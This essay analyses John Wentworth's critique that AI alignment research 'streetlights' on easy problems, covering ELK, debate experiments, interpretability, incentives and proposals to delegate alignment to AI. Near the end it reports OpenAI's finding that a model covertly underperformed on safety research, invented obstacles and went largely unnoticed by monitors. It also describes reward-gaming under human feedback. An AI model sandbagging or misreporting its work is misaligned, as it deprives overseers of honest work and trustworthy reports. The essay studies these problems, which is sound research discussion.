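# John Wentworth's streetlighting critique of AI alignment research

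## What the post claims and what it takes for granted

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems, including systems far more capable than people, pursue the goals that people intend for them. On 26 December 2024 John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, published *The Field of AI Alignment: A Postmortem, and What To Do About It* on LessWrong, a forum where much of the field's informal debate takes place. Wentworth argues that most alignment researchers choose problems on which progress is easy, and that solving those problems would do little to help humanity survive the arrival of very powerful AI.

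Wentworth opens with an old joke. A policeman finds a drunk man searching for his keys under a streetlight and helps him look. After a few minutes the policeman asks the man if he lost them there. The man says no, he lost them in the park, but "this is where the light is". Wentworth uses "streetlight" as a verb, meaning to pick a problem because progress on it is easy to make and to see, whether or not the problem bears on the goal.

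The "postmortem" in the subtitle is for Wentworth's hope that alignment would pass from a "pre-paradigmatic" to a "paradigmatic" stage, terms from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. In a pre-paradigmatic field, researchers do not agree on which questions matter, which methods to trust or what an answer would look like, so one person's work seldom builds on another's. Once they share a paradigm, results accumulate. Much of Wentworth's relative optimism about AI rested on alignment making this change and then speeding up, and by the end of 2024 he judged the hope "basically dead". He concedes that some shared methods have formed, but he complains that, as ideas compete for researchers' attention, work on easy problems has spread more than work on the problems that are plausible bottlenecks to survival.

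Wentworth's premise is that most of the field is streetlighting. He attributes this to careers and grants that continue where there is output to show, and to AI companies that prefer accounts of the risk compatible with racing ahead. He also blames newcomers' tendency to recoil from problems that offer no starting point, and a recruiting pipeline that brings in people without the technical depth to find one. He proposes recruiting people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc and letting them form a community mostly apart from the existing field.

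Wentworth's explanation of why researchers choose tractable problems doesn't show that those problems are the wrong ones to work on. He acknowledges this when discussing the largest cause, careers and grants, noting that it remains "totally possible that the easy things are the right things to focus on". If funders reward visible output, a field will fill up with tractable work whether or not that work is valuable. A reader who thinks the work is valuable can therefore accept his whole causal account and see nothing to fix.

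### The research in dispute

Wentworth illustrates the argument with two invented newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), and Bob spends the same time on debate.

ELK is the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when people's own observations could mislead them. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, posed it in 2021 using the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault while the owners watch through a camera. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens. The AI may well represent the theft somewhere in its internal model of the vault, but the owners still see a diamond. Suppose also that the owners trained the AI to answer questions by rewarding answers that looked correct to them. An AI that reports the truth and an AI that reports whatever a person would conclude from the camera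 give the same answers in every case the owners can check. Their answers differ only when the camera is wrong, and the owners, who most need the truth in those cases, can't tell which answer to reward.

Wentworth thinks the difficulty starts with sensor tampering, which can make a problem undetectable. The usual cycle of trying something, seeing it fail and fixing it then no longer works. Researchers reach what he calls the real core of ELK when they ask whether anyone could solve it without relying on accurate feedback from the sensors at all.

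Debate is a proposal for supervising AI by having two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge. Its supporters hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose, so a judge who could not answer the question alone can still pick the honest side. A newcomer can build a small version in a few months and measure how often the judge gets the answer right. Bob ends up with "toy but tangible outputs" and carries on. Alice, who understands ELK well enough to see that she has no way to start and make real progress on it, moves to another subject.

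Wentworth introduces the premise in an aside, by stipulating that Bob, an imaginary person, has made no progress on any probable bottleneck of alignment. One commenter called the treatment of the two problems "massively overconfident". The commenter argued that the theoretical objections to ELK and debate concern worst cases and do not prove that no combination of partial methods could work. The commenter added that researchers often abandon trial and error at the first apparent obstacle.

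Debate falls within prosaic alignment, the field's name for research that works with current machine-learning methods and models. The most widely used prosaic technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on human raters' approval or disapproval of its answers. The 2023 Effective Altruism Forum essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues that this method works fairly well on current models but depends on human supervision, and that people will not be able to supervise superhuman models reliably. Much prosaic research tries to extend the reach of human supervision. Wentworth does not believe that prosaic alignment as a whole brings anyone closer to solving the hard problems, by which he means the obstacles that any plan for aligning AI much smarter than humans must overcome. Researchers disagree about what those obstacles are.

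Agent foundations, at the other end of the field, is mathematical and conceptual research on what agents, goals and abstractions are. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) pioneered it. Interpretability research studies what happens inside trained neural networks. Many people would count it as prosaic because it deals with existing models, but Wentworth does not. In the comments he wrote that most interpretability work is poor but that the field rewards the right things tolerably well, and that it might plausibly handle the core problems if it had about ten times as long as it seems to have. His critique therefore doesn't cover all empirical work, although a reader of the post alone could easily miss this.

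### The unargued premise

Wentworth does not defend his starting point. He says he will "mostly take that claim as given", and he expects a large majority of the field to reject it. He supposes that nearly every researcher has some account of why their work is not streetlighting, or of why searching under the light is right for them. A fair treatment would answer each account, which he estimates would take hundreds of pages that nobody will ever write. He links instead to two earlier works, his own sequence of posts called "Why Not Just..." and an essay by Nate Soares of MIRI, "How Various Plans Miss the Hard Bits of the Alignment Challenge". Both contain arguments for why particular research proposals fail.

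Wentworth is writing for people who already agree that the field has gone wrong and want to know why. He says that researchers who think their work is useful are "not the intended audience", and that if they defend themselves in the comments he will send them to the linked posts. He apologises to them twice and admits that, from their perspective, he is being very unfair.

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel answered the post with a parody. He is a researcher from the circle around ILIAD, the 2024 conference on mathematical alignment theory that Wentworth holds up as a model. The parody copies a passage in which Wentworth imagines the head of an AI company choosing whichever theory of risk lets the company keep racing. In Gietelink Oldenziel's version, a physicist turned alignment researcher named John can write criticism by engaging carefully with other researchers' work or by dismissing it provocatively.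 He adopts dismissal as his official strategy because it doesn't require him to understand what they are doing. Gietelink Oldenziel is objecting to Wentworth's method, because a critic who refuses to consider the defence of a research programme never has to find out whether that defence is any good.

Wentworth can reply that he investigated this in the posts he links to. But Thomas Kwa, reviewing *The Field of AI Alignment* a year later, wrote that the links do not sufficiently explain why Wentworth holds his view. Wentworth's list of rationalisations that researchers use to avoid hard problems includes the claims that an easier version of a problem will yield useful marginal progress, and that work on near-term AI will produce systems able to help with the rest. These are also the main serious arguments for prosaic alignment. Someone may hold a sound position for a bad reason, but Wentworth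 assumes that the position is wrong when he calls it a rationalisation, and only the object-level argument he sets aside could show that.

The post gives doubters no evidence that most alignment research is misdirected. Wentworth writes for readers who already accept that premise, which is legitimate, because a diagnosis of a field's troubles would be unreadable if it had to reargue every technical dispute first.

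Others had made the accusation before Wentworth, and not always against the same people. Earlier in 2024 a former member of MIRI's agent foundations team, who writes on LessWrong as TsviBT, said that nearly all alignment work since about 2004 had been streetlighting, including work by former teammates. On this account, a theorist who takes a small, formalised piece of a large topic such as decision-making, and works on it because the mathematics is interesting, is also streetlighting. TsviBT thought this was largely the right way to do science in general, since most of mathematics and technology has advanced by building on what people already understood, but probably too slow for making AI safe. Another participant, who had worked on decision theory, suggested that the problems might just be very hard, and asked what the streetlight corresponds to and why anyone should believe that researchers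 had overexplored the area it lights. The same questions apply to Wentworth, because a critic who says that people are looking in the wrong place needs some idea of where they should look.

### Where Wentworth thinks the keys are

Wentworth had set out his idea a year earlier in *The Plan* (2023). He hopes researchers will first clear up their confusions about agency and abstraction, well enough to build interpretability tools that keep working in new conditions. They would then look through an AI's internal concepts for one that would make a good goal, and write that goal into the part of the system that steers its efforts, a step he calls "Retarget the Search". Rather than bet on this route alone, he looks for "robust bottlenecks", subproblems that block many different routes, because he thinks these are likely to block the unforeseen route that history actually takes.

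Wentworth has mainly worked on the bottleneck of natural abstraction, the question of which structures in an environment a wide variety of minds will come to use as concepts, and how to recognise those structures inside a trained network. A container of gas illustrates why he expects different minds to use the same concepts. The molecules collide chaotically, so even slight uncertainty about their starting positions soon makes almost everything about the gas unpredictable, and only the total energy still helps to predict its distant future. Any observer without perfect knowledge, human or machine, therefore has reason to summarise the gas in the same way.

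Wentworth thinks current interpretability tools mostly skip this question. Researchers decide that single neurons, or directions in the space of a network's activations, are the units that carry meaning, and then find that each unit responds to several unrelated things. He attributes this to researchers picking structures that were easy to measure instead of discovering which ones the network uses. This is the same streetlighting criticism, applied to individual experiments.

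Wentworth wants concepts that hold up under optimisation pressure, and he makes this precise with a short mathematical argument. Let *U* be what people really want and *V* the objective they manage to write down, and suppose that the two never differ by more than ε in any situation. An AI that maximises *V* will then choose an option that falls short of the best possible by at most 2ε as measured by *U*, because *V* can be at most ε too high for the chosen option and at most ε too low for the best one. Small errors therefore do little harm, even if they occur everywhere. The danger is that *V* is badly wrong in some region, because strong optimisation tends to lead there. For example, Soviet planners who judged a nail factory by the number of nails got useless thumbtacks, and when they switched to weight they got useless lumps of metal.

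Wentworth takes his example of a definition that holds up against an adversary from information theory. Engineers who want to stop a device from leaking a secret by radio might ensure that the signal has zero correlation with the secret, but an adversary could still recover the secret from subtler statistics. If they ensure zero mutual information, no adversary can learn anything about the secret from the signal. Wentworth wants equally robust tools for concepts such as human goals.

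This standard explains much of his impatience with prosaic work. A good result on today's models comes from the region where the approximation holds, and he asks whether the result will still hold when everything around it has changed. His own approach is also open to doubt. One commenter allowed that the mathematics of natural abstraction might be correct, but gave an "extremely low probability" to advanced AI systems using such abstractions widely enough to make retargeting feasible. Another seriously doubted that the first transformative systems will contain an explicitly represented goal that could be replaced.

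### Reception

The post was widely read. In June 2026, GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to LessWrong, listed it with 324 karma (the site's weighted vote total) and 176 comments. It ranked 28th by karma among the 4,826 posts of 2024, tied with the 27th, and only four of the posts above it had more comments.

LessWrong also reviews each year's posts after a delay, and its members vote on which have lasting value. The January 2026 announcement *Deeper reviews for the top 15 of the 2024 review* lists the preliminary top 50 by author. Wentworth appears at 24th and 31st, and since the announcement links to the postmortem, it is very probably one of the two. Reviewers disagreed about the post. Kwa gave it −4 and guessed that it owed its karma to being provocative. Another reviewer had paid it little attention when it came out, but found much of it insightful on rereading and gave it +4. This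 reviewer would have scored it higher, but thought that good alignment work can also come from people who follow their curiosity and research taste without aiming directly at the problem.

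## Does work on easier problems help with the hard ones?

Wentworth relies on Soares's essay and his own earlier posts to defend his premise. Both try to show that a popular plan could succeed by its own standards without addressing the main difficulty.

### Why popular plans might miss the problem

In 2022, Soares judged research plans by how well they address a difficulty he calls the sharp left turn. He expects that an AI's abilities will at some point start to generalise far beyond its training, while whatever made it behave well in training will not generalise with them. He cites human evolution as a precedent. Natural selection shaped people to leave descendants, but they invented birth control once they were clever enough.

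He examines ELK among other plans. In his version, developers train a second system alongside the main AI to report what the main AI knows. When the reports show that the AI is starting to consider deception, a third system uses that information to bring out the bad behaviour where training can correct it. The hope is that any process that can create a mind can also create a decoder for it.

Soares thinks this could fail in two ways. The AI might gain its new abilities from something other than training, as humans accumulated technology through culture rather than genes, and further training might not correct the AI quickly. Its concepts might also become too advanced for the decoder. He imagines someone who scans animals' brains throughout evolution and has decoded most of the visual cortex by the time primates appear, but then encounters abstract thoughts about topology. A decoder that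 kept up would have to be very capable, and would probably go through a sharp left turn of its own. Developers would then need to keep the decoder honest through that change, which is the problem they started with.

The argument is strong if the sharp left turn happens. If abilities grow gradually and mostly through training, developers can retrain the decoder as they go, and much of the objection no longer applies. Soares believes ELK's supporters assume this gradual growth, but his essay assumes the sharp left turn, which he described in an earlier post. One defender of ELK complained that he had said little more than "you might not be able to solve ELK". Soares warns that the opponents in his imaginary dialogues may be cruder than the real ones.

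Wentworth's argument against reinforcement learning from human feedback doesn't depend on a sudden jump in AI capabilities. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), he compares the method to a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on the executive's dashboard. The developers fix some faults, but they also stop the software from reporting the rest. Customers have as much trouble as before, and nobody at the company can see it. Human raters likewise reward an AI for results that look good, so training removes the faults they notice and favours the ones they systematically overlook. In one experiment, a simulated robot hand learned to place itself in front of a ball so that it looked as if it was holding the ball. Wentworth calls the method "uniquely terrible" because it makes problems harder to see, and engineers have to see a problem before they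 can fix it.

A commenter objected that Wentworth treats trial and error as something that either works or fails. The commenter argued that it can work to any degree, that humanity survives if it works well enough, and that human feedback might make it work well enough if developers do not overuse that feedback. Wentworth replied that companies will do this work anyway, since customers complain, engineers log the faults, and someone trains them away, so an alignment researcher who joins in changes nothing. This differs from his original objection, because work can be useful without needing more people. He added that the real crux was his belief, with probability close to 1, that trial and error will fail for very advanced AI. The commenter pointed out that Wentworth supported this by quoting Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, who rates the danger far lower.

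### Would the work still matter later?

Soares judges each research programme by whether achieving its stated goals would solve the hard problem. He thinks natural abstraction research meets this test, though he doubts its central hypothesis and does not expect it to succeed. If he saw a hundred largely unrelated programmes of that kind, he would start to think the odds were good. He thinks research on training AI to be truthful does not meet the test, because it presupposes some way of keeping a very capable system aimed at any chosen goal.

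Wentworth gave his own test in the comments on the postmortem. He asked whether a piece of work is general enough to stay relevant once the rest of the problem is solved, given that solving the rest will change many other things in ways nobody can yet predict.

The two tests can give different results. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, for example, built a benchmark from pictures of faces with words written on them. In the labelled pictures the expression and the word always match, so a classifier can't tell which of them the label refers to. In the unlabelled pictures they differ, and the classifier should detect the mismatch and ask a person about, say, a smiling face marked "SAD". Armstrong hopes that the same approach will let a more capable AI update its goals correctly when its picture of the world changes. Soares thinks the technique is worth having, but he doesn't think it addresses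 how to point a very capable AI at a goal. He says it would make a good extra safeguard for someone who had already managed that. The technique therefore fails his test but might pass Wentworth's, since it would still be of some use after the rest was solved.

Leo Gao, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, doubted that anyone can apply such tests reliably in advance. Gao agreed that most prosaic alignment work is streetlighting, but compared Wentworth to the older language and vision researchers who dismissed neural networks. They said that networks learned syntax without meaning, or lacked a model of the world, and concluded that making them bigger was no progress towards real intelligence. Their criticisms were partly true, since even recent networks had trouble with reasoning that people find easy. But Gao argued that they were wrong to conclude from these weaknesses that nothing important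 had happened.

Wentworth accepted that progress on a hard problem can be indirect, but he said that in many cases a project is clearly making neither direct nor indirect progress. He was also less concerned about the amount of poor work than about poor work spreading best. Gao answered that AI research had once looked the same. Many academics disliked GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and almost nobody noticed when the paper on scaling laws came out, showing how performance improves with size. Gao said nobody could tell at the time whether a program that wrote a fake news story about unicorns was a first step towards general intelligence or an amusement.

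Gao's GPT-2 analogy is a good reason to distrust confident dismissals, but it doesn't show that any particular line of alignment research resembles GPT-2. Gao chose the analogy after learning which approach had succeeded, and says that at least 90 per cent of the papers at a leading machine-learning conference are useless for building general AI. Researchers who scaled up networks could also watch them improve at tasks that people could check. Wentworth worries that in alignment, results may look good when they are not.

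### Interpretability and four other areas

Gao's example of prosaic work that might generalise was interpretability, which Wentworth largely exempts from his criticism.

Parts of the field have since lowered their aims. Many researchers had put their hopes in sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's activity into many separate features, each ideally with one meaning. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that these features did worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and made the tools a lower priority. That December the team, led by Neel Nanda, announced a turn to "pragmatic interpretability". Its members had found progress towards fully reverse-engineering networks disappointing, so they would start from practical safety problems, use the simplest method that works, and measure their progress on tasks that give quick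 feedback. Gao published a defence of the more ambitious goal the same month.

Soares had worried about something like this in 2022. He supported interpretability, but thought it would solve the hard problem only if the tools still worked on difficult concepts after a sharp left turn, the AI's design happened to make the AI easy to aim, and researchers understood the design well enough to aim it. He thought the field was pursuing "much lower and more achievable targets". The pragmatic turn moves one leading team further from his standard. The team would answer that quick feedback keeps it from working for years on methods that don't help, and its own experience with sparse autoencoders is evidence for that.

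Gao went on to name four other areas that seemed plausibly good:

- In work on model organisms, researchers deliberately produce a feared failure, such as a model that behaves well only to deceive its trainers, and look for the fewest assumptions needed to get it.
- The science of generalisation asks why networks sometimes carry what they have learned into new situations and sometimes do not.
- Work on robust reward models concerns the networks that stand in for human raters during training. Gao wants ones that stay well calibrated under attack, so that optimising hard against them never ends in catastrophe.
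- Scalable oversight looks for ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. Gao proposed using people in place of the AI, to learn whether debate's faults can be patched and whether a supervisor can get good work out of experts with other aims.

Wentworth called all four "basically useless in practice" for aligning AI significantly smarter than people, even as preparation for having AI do the research. He said useful versions might exist, but they did not resemble any work he had heard of. He thought demonstrations of alarming behaviour could help the political cause of AI safety. He later made an exception for singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how networks learn, though he thought it was mostly valuable for interpretability.

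He gave no reasons for this verdict, and for reward models it is hard to reconcile with his own argument that the danger lies in regions where a written objective is badly wrong. A reward model that stayed reliable under attack would have no such regions. Wentworth may believe that nobody is on course to build one, but that would be an objection to current methods, not to the problem. Another commenter doubted the area's relevance because most models do not consult a reward model once they are in use, and developers can limit how hard they optimise against one during training. A third commenter said that anyone who hopes to delegate research to AI will need some form of oversight, and should want to know exactly how each method fails.

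One commenter who shared Wentworth's fears complained that critics like him repeat the general worry without connecting it to the details of the research. In the commenter's experience, researchers often listen, and sometimes change direction, when someone explains in terms specific to their project how it could turn out not to matter. Wentworth had recently written such a critique of AI control, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are working against their users. He replied that he expected "basically-zero people" to do anything useful as a result of that critique.

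### What experiments on debate have found

Ryan Kidd helps run MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors for about ten weeks. In a comment, he called Wentworth's treatment of ELK and debate "massively overconfident". He wants people to test both ideas before giving up on them, and he cites a debate experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024).

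Khan and colleagues tested debate on questions about long stories, each with one right and one wrong answer. Two language models that could read the story argued for opposite answers. The judge, either a weaker model or a person, saw their arguments and any quotations they used from the story, but not the story itself. Model judges chose correctly 76 per cent of the time and human judges 88 per cent, compared with 48 and 60 per cent without the debate. Judges also did better when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, which is some evidence against the fear that skilled arguers will mislead people.

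These judges hadn't seen the story, but they could have understood it. Wentworth worries about judges who lack understanding. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* he imagines a medieval lord watching an enemy mix the ingredients of gunpowder. One AI says the powder will explode, and another says the mixing is a ritual that lets the enemy see from afar. The lord doesn't know enough chemistry to judge the arguments, however long the AIs debate.

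Later work suggests that the difference matters. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tested debate on a wider range of tasks. Debate clearly beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. Results on tasks without that gap were mixed. A related weakness is that a dishonest debater can build an argument so long and tangled that even an honest opponent can't find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, describes a form of debate in which this tactic stops working under certain mathematical assumptions. Wentworth could still say that none of this addresses the lord's predicament, but it is progress on objections that theorists had raised, and experiments helped to show where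 the method is weak.

### Is theory any closer?

Wentworth compares easy problems with hard ones, so it matters whether researchers agree on which problems are hard. Thomas Kwa points out that Soares and Wentworth list different ones. Soares treats the sharp left turn as central. Wentworth says that a sudden jump in abilities and deliberate deception are not among the most robust ways for trial and error to fail, and he gives more weight to hidden faults and to people not knowing what to look for. Soares also rejects the key hypothesis of Wentworth's programme. A researcher who wanted to work only on the hard problems would therefore get different advice from each of them.

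Kwa adds that theorists can persist too long with a doomed approach. An experimenter usually finds out when a method fails, but a theorist may spend years producing sound mathematics that has no bearing on real AI. Nate Showell went further, calling theory the ungrounded part of the field. Another critic compared agent foundations to string theory, where physicists still dispute the worth of beautiful mathematics they can't test. This critic argued that for every simplified model that captures a complicated system, a great many similar ones don't, and that researchers can tell them apart only through contact with real systems.

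A defender of natural abstraction answered that empirical work also has a gap. A researcher who wants to know if a model is deceiving its users might find the part that is active when it deceives, but the same part might be active when the model represents other people's deceptions. The researcher has to know what deception is before looking, and that is a conceptual question. In practice both sides have a point, and Armstrong moved between them. After many years working on how to extend an AI's goals to new situations, he concluded that philosophy and mathematics had for the time being "run their course" and that further theory would have to come out of experiments.

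The remaining argument for theory is that time is short. TsviBT grants that streetlighting would eventually succeed, but expects AI to arrive first. But a lack of time is just as much a problem for slow theoretical work. Soares wrote that at the previous decade's rate of progress, the MIRI-supported work he most approved of would take about a century to yield enough understanding of minds to align them. He hoped that early breakthroughs would lead to others, or that fifty people would find something that three to six had missed. If time is that short, the choice between the two kinds of work depends on which could speed up more, and AI is the obvious candidate for speeding up either.

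### Leaving the hard research to AI

In *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects*, Wentworth says the most common way to avoid the hard parts of alignment is to leave them to a future AI. If that plan worked, much prosaic research would be useful, because it would only have to make the first AIs that do alignment research trustworthy enough to take over work on the hard parts.

In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), part of his "Why Not Just..." sequence, Wentworth argues against relying on an AI to solve alignment. He begins with a video in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them in green ink. A client this ignorant can't tell a real expert from a confident fraud, and may not notice that the work is worthless. Trial and error can't help a client who doesn't know that anything has gone wrong. Wentworth argues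 that people who ask an AI to solve alignment would be in the same position, and that if they train it by rewarding answers they think are good, they will reward whatever looks like expertise to them.

Wentworth gives the example of someone who asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan the model has just proposed. A colleague with interpretability tools confirms that the model is only predicting what text would follow the question. Their boss concludes that it isn't trying to deceive anyone and trusts the answer, although a prediction of text isn't evidence of whether the plan is good. Wentworth expects real mistakes to be subtler. Better software might prevent some of them, but its designers would have to know which mistakes to guard against. He therefore advises that people who hope to delegate alignment to AI get better at the hard parts themselves,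 and thinks even partial understanding would help.

Critics replied that people routinely delegate work they couldn't do themselves, because checking work is usually easier than producing it. One reviewer observed that if this were false in alignment, even someone who had solved the problem could never convince anybody. But the reviewer also worried that, even if developers trained an AI to explain its answers clearly, they would be testing it on questions they understand and then relying on it for questions they don't.

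In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, proposes first automating the research that people can check by experiment or formal proof, then using the results to help automate conceptual research, which is harder to judge. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, he expects companies to spend heavily on the problem of evaluating AI's work because other sciences face it too, and he takes some comfort in this. He acknowledges that mistakes in those sciences may do less harm and that the solutions may come too late. A commenter on the same essay added that developers can ultimately measure AI's capabilities by revenue or by the output of chips and electricity, while evaluating alignment depends on human judgement that may be wrong.

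Carlsmith's first step needs AI to do research that people can check, and in mathematics AI now does. In November 2026, as Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a central conjecture about the limits of algebraic computation that had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs have versions for Lean, a program that checks each step, so people can trust a result they had not managed to prove themselves. But mathematicians had already stated the conjecture exactly. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement about agents or goals, but not that the statement captures what people need from a safe AI. If theorists can supply the right statements, proving them may no longer take long, which makes Soares's estimate of a century look less secure.

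Results on everyday research are more uneven. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks they received in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models. Researchers know how to specify most of these tasks, whereas Wentworth's objection concerns work that the person delegating it does not understand.

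OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, from the same month, describes something closer to what Wentworth fears. OpenAI's staff had seen its GPT-6 Astra model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16 per cent when it was presented as capabilities research. The model did not say that it was doing worse, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, though OpenAI did not find the exact cause. For many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, the company thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right. Anyone who relied on those monitors would have been in the position of Wentworth's client, although the confusion he describes between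 client and expert is innocent and this was not. OpenAI could measure the gap because it had matched tasks and could grade them. On Wentworth's account, nobody is yet expert enough to grade answers to the hard problems that reliably.

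## Why researchers would drift towards easy problems

If nobody can yet grade work on the hard problems, funders and employers have to judge researchers by something else. Wentworth thinks they judge by visible output, and he considers this the largest cause of streetlighting.

### What careers and grants reward

*The Field of AI Alignment* describes two invented newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice sees that she can't make progress on ELK and moves to technical governance, while Bob gets small results on debate that keep him working and his funders supporting him. Wentworth says that if Alice had stayed, she might have worked without progress until she burned out, or lost her funding because she had nothing to show. Everyone in the story acts sensibly, since Alice judges her situation accurately and a funder who stops paying for work without results is being prudent.

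Some invented numbers illustrate how strong the effect could be. Suppose 50 newcomers start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and after each round funders renew only those who produced output. The chance of producing output in a round is 30 per cent on a hard problem and 70 per cent on an easy one. After three rounds, 50 × 0.3³ ≈ 1 person is still working on hard problems and 50 × 0.7³ ≈ 17 are still working on easy ones. The share of researchers working on easy problems has risen from 50 to about 93 per cent.

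New recruits would weaken this drift. If another 100 people arrive every round, again evenly split, the field settles at about 70 per cent easy work. But nearly all its veterans are on easy problems, and because they supervise newcomers and review their grant applications, later arrivals probably won't split evenly. Funders could also narrow the gap by treating a well-understood failure such as Alice's as a research result. If they renewed half of the people on hard problems instead of 30 per cent, the share of easy work among the original survivors would fall to about 73 per cent. One commenter doubted that any large funder can tell research that is really aimed at the problem from research that isn't.

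The model doesn't take the value of the work into account, so it can't show that easy work is useless. But it implies that researchers would have stayed with prosaic research whether or not it was useful, which weakens the argument that it must be useful because so many capable people have stayed with it for years.

Gao pointed out that most work in many fields is poor, often predictably so and partly because of bad incentives, but that a few people do good work anyway. Kwa repeated the point in his review and added that expecting better of alignment sets a very high standard. Wentworth's complaint that poor work spreads best is different and more serious. A field can make progress despite a lot of poor work if people notice the good work and build on it. If they mostly notice and copy the poor work, good results stay isolated and newcomers learn the wrong lessons. Wentworth offers no measure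 of what spreads, although someone could check which papers newcomers read and extend.

### The pull of the AI companies

Wentworth treats AI companies as a special case of selection. He imagines Sam, the head of an AI company, who wants to win the race to general AI and also needs a safety strategy. Sam may want political cover, or he may be honestly worried but prone to rationalising. Sam meets two prominent thinkers, Eliezer and Paul. The names point to Sam Altman of OpenAI, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Paul Christiano. Eliezer's theory holds that alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing, while Paul's theory, on a loose reading, sometimes permits racing. Sam adopts Paul's theory as company policy, and the version that spreads through the company is friendlier to racing than anything Paul believes.

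Sam chooses a theory because it permits racing, which is different from choosing a problem because it is easy. The two choices coincide if a company that intends to keep building models wants safety research it can do on them, since most of that research is prosaic. Even Kwa, who rejected most of the post, wrote that the companies certainly have an incentive to think alignment is easy.

The effect on the field depends on how many of its researchers the companies employ. A commenter from Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, estimated that they employ more than half of the people in AI safety, weighted by talent, and argued that the field's sense of how hard alignment is, and of its own progress, largely follows from the companies' incentives. Weighting by talent makes the estimate partly a matter of judgement, but if it is even roughly right, Wentworth's special case covers much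 of the field.

Jozdien, another commenter, described how hiring could produce the same result even if nobody at the top picks a convenient theory. The companies do engineering-heavy alignment work, so they hire very good engineers, who can make immediate progress on a problem they are given without spending long deciding which broad direction to take.

In 2026, Jan Kulveit of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague added money and status to the reasons for this drift. He recalled that at a retreat in early 2023, the group discussed several ways to get more out of language models, such as giving them space to write out their intermediate reasoning. The ideas looked likely to speed up AI, so the group published none of them and continued its theoretical work. It then had trouble keeping people and raising money, although its funding has since improved. Kulveit thinks that if the group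 had pursued those ideas, it might have grown and made its members richer and better known. Funders and peers give almost no credit for steps a group chooses not to take. Alice has the same difficulty, because finding that she had no way to approach ELK leaves nothing for anyone to reward.

Kulveit doubts that most people respond to such incentives by knowingly trading safety for money. He thinks their beliefs shift until the rewarding choice looks harmless or even helpful, and that intelligence doesn't protect them, because clever people produce cleverer justifications. Wentworth answered that he could probably earn ten times as much by working on AI capabilities, but would rather not die. He says that whenever he feels the pull of mainstream status, something in him screams "IT'S A TRAP!". Kulveit believes that Wentworth can resist these incentives, and says he himself knows perhaps tens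 of others who can, which is too few to staff a field.

### Ngo's rival explanation

Kulveit was commenting on Richard Ngo's *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026), which gives a different account of how alignment research went wrong. Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, argues that alignment researchers did much to advance AI capabilities over the past decade while believing, or saying, that they were making AI safer.

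Ngo attributes this to two failings that made each other worse. The future could unfold in so many ways that a researcher can nearly always find one in which a favoured project helps. And the community was so afraid of publicly criticising powerful people that it could not expose those who abused such arguments. He calls the combination "pragmatic alignment".

One of his examples is WebGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model that could search the internet. When Ngo joined OpenAI in 2021, the project's leader, John Schulman, presented it partly as an alignment project, arguing that a model that can look things up will be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined it. According to Ngo, WebGPT was the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, which one member of the team described to him as "WebGPT minus the Web".

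Ngo's main example of an argument that can be made to justify any project is the "overhang". If computer chips become plentiful while AI software stays primitive, a later advance in software could run on all those chips at once, and AI would improve dangerously fast. Some people concluded that it was safer to improve the software early. Others made the same argument for increasing investment, or public awareness of what AI can do. Each argument assumes that some other input will limit progress later, but Ngo observes that few limits remain once safety researchers have found reasons to speed up every input. He recalls Altman telling him that faster progress on algorithms would relieve an overhang in computing power. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which contradicted that argument.

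Researchers dispute how much any of this mattered. Christiano, who worked on human feedback at OpenAI, has argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if the company had instead trained it on examples of good dialogue. Ngo replied by citing OpenAI's report that its raters preferred a model trained with human feedback to one more than a hundred times larger trained without it. Beth Barnes noted that the smaller model had learned to please those same raters, so the comparison probably makes it look better than it is.

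Wentworth says researchers drift towards whatever they can make progress on, including problems that nobody profits from solving, while Ngo says they drift towards levers that feel important, which tend to come with money, prestige and closeness to power. WebGPT fits both accounts, since it was tractable engineering and what OpenAI wanted. TsviBT's complaint about former teammates at MIRI fits only Wentworth's, because no AI company stood to gain from the small formal problems in decision theory they picked. Scaling up language models fits Ngo's better. It was expensive and uncertain, and Ngo says that Dario Amodei, who then ran OpenAI's safety team, justified it largely by its benefits for alignment research.

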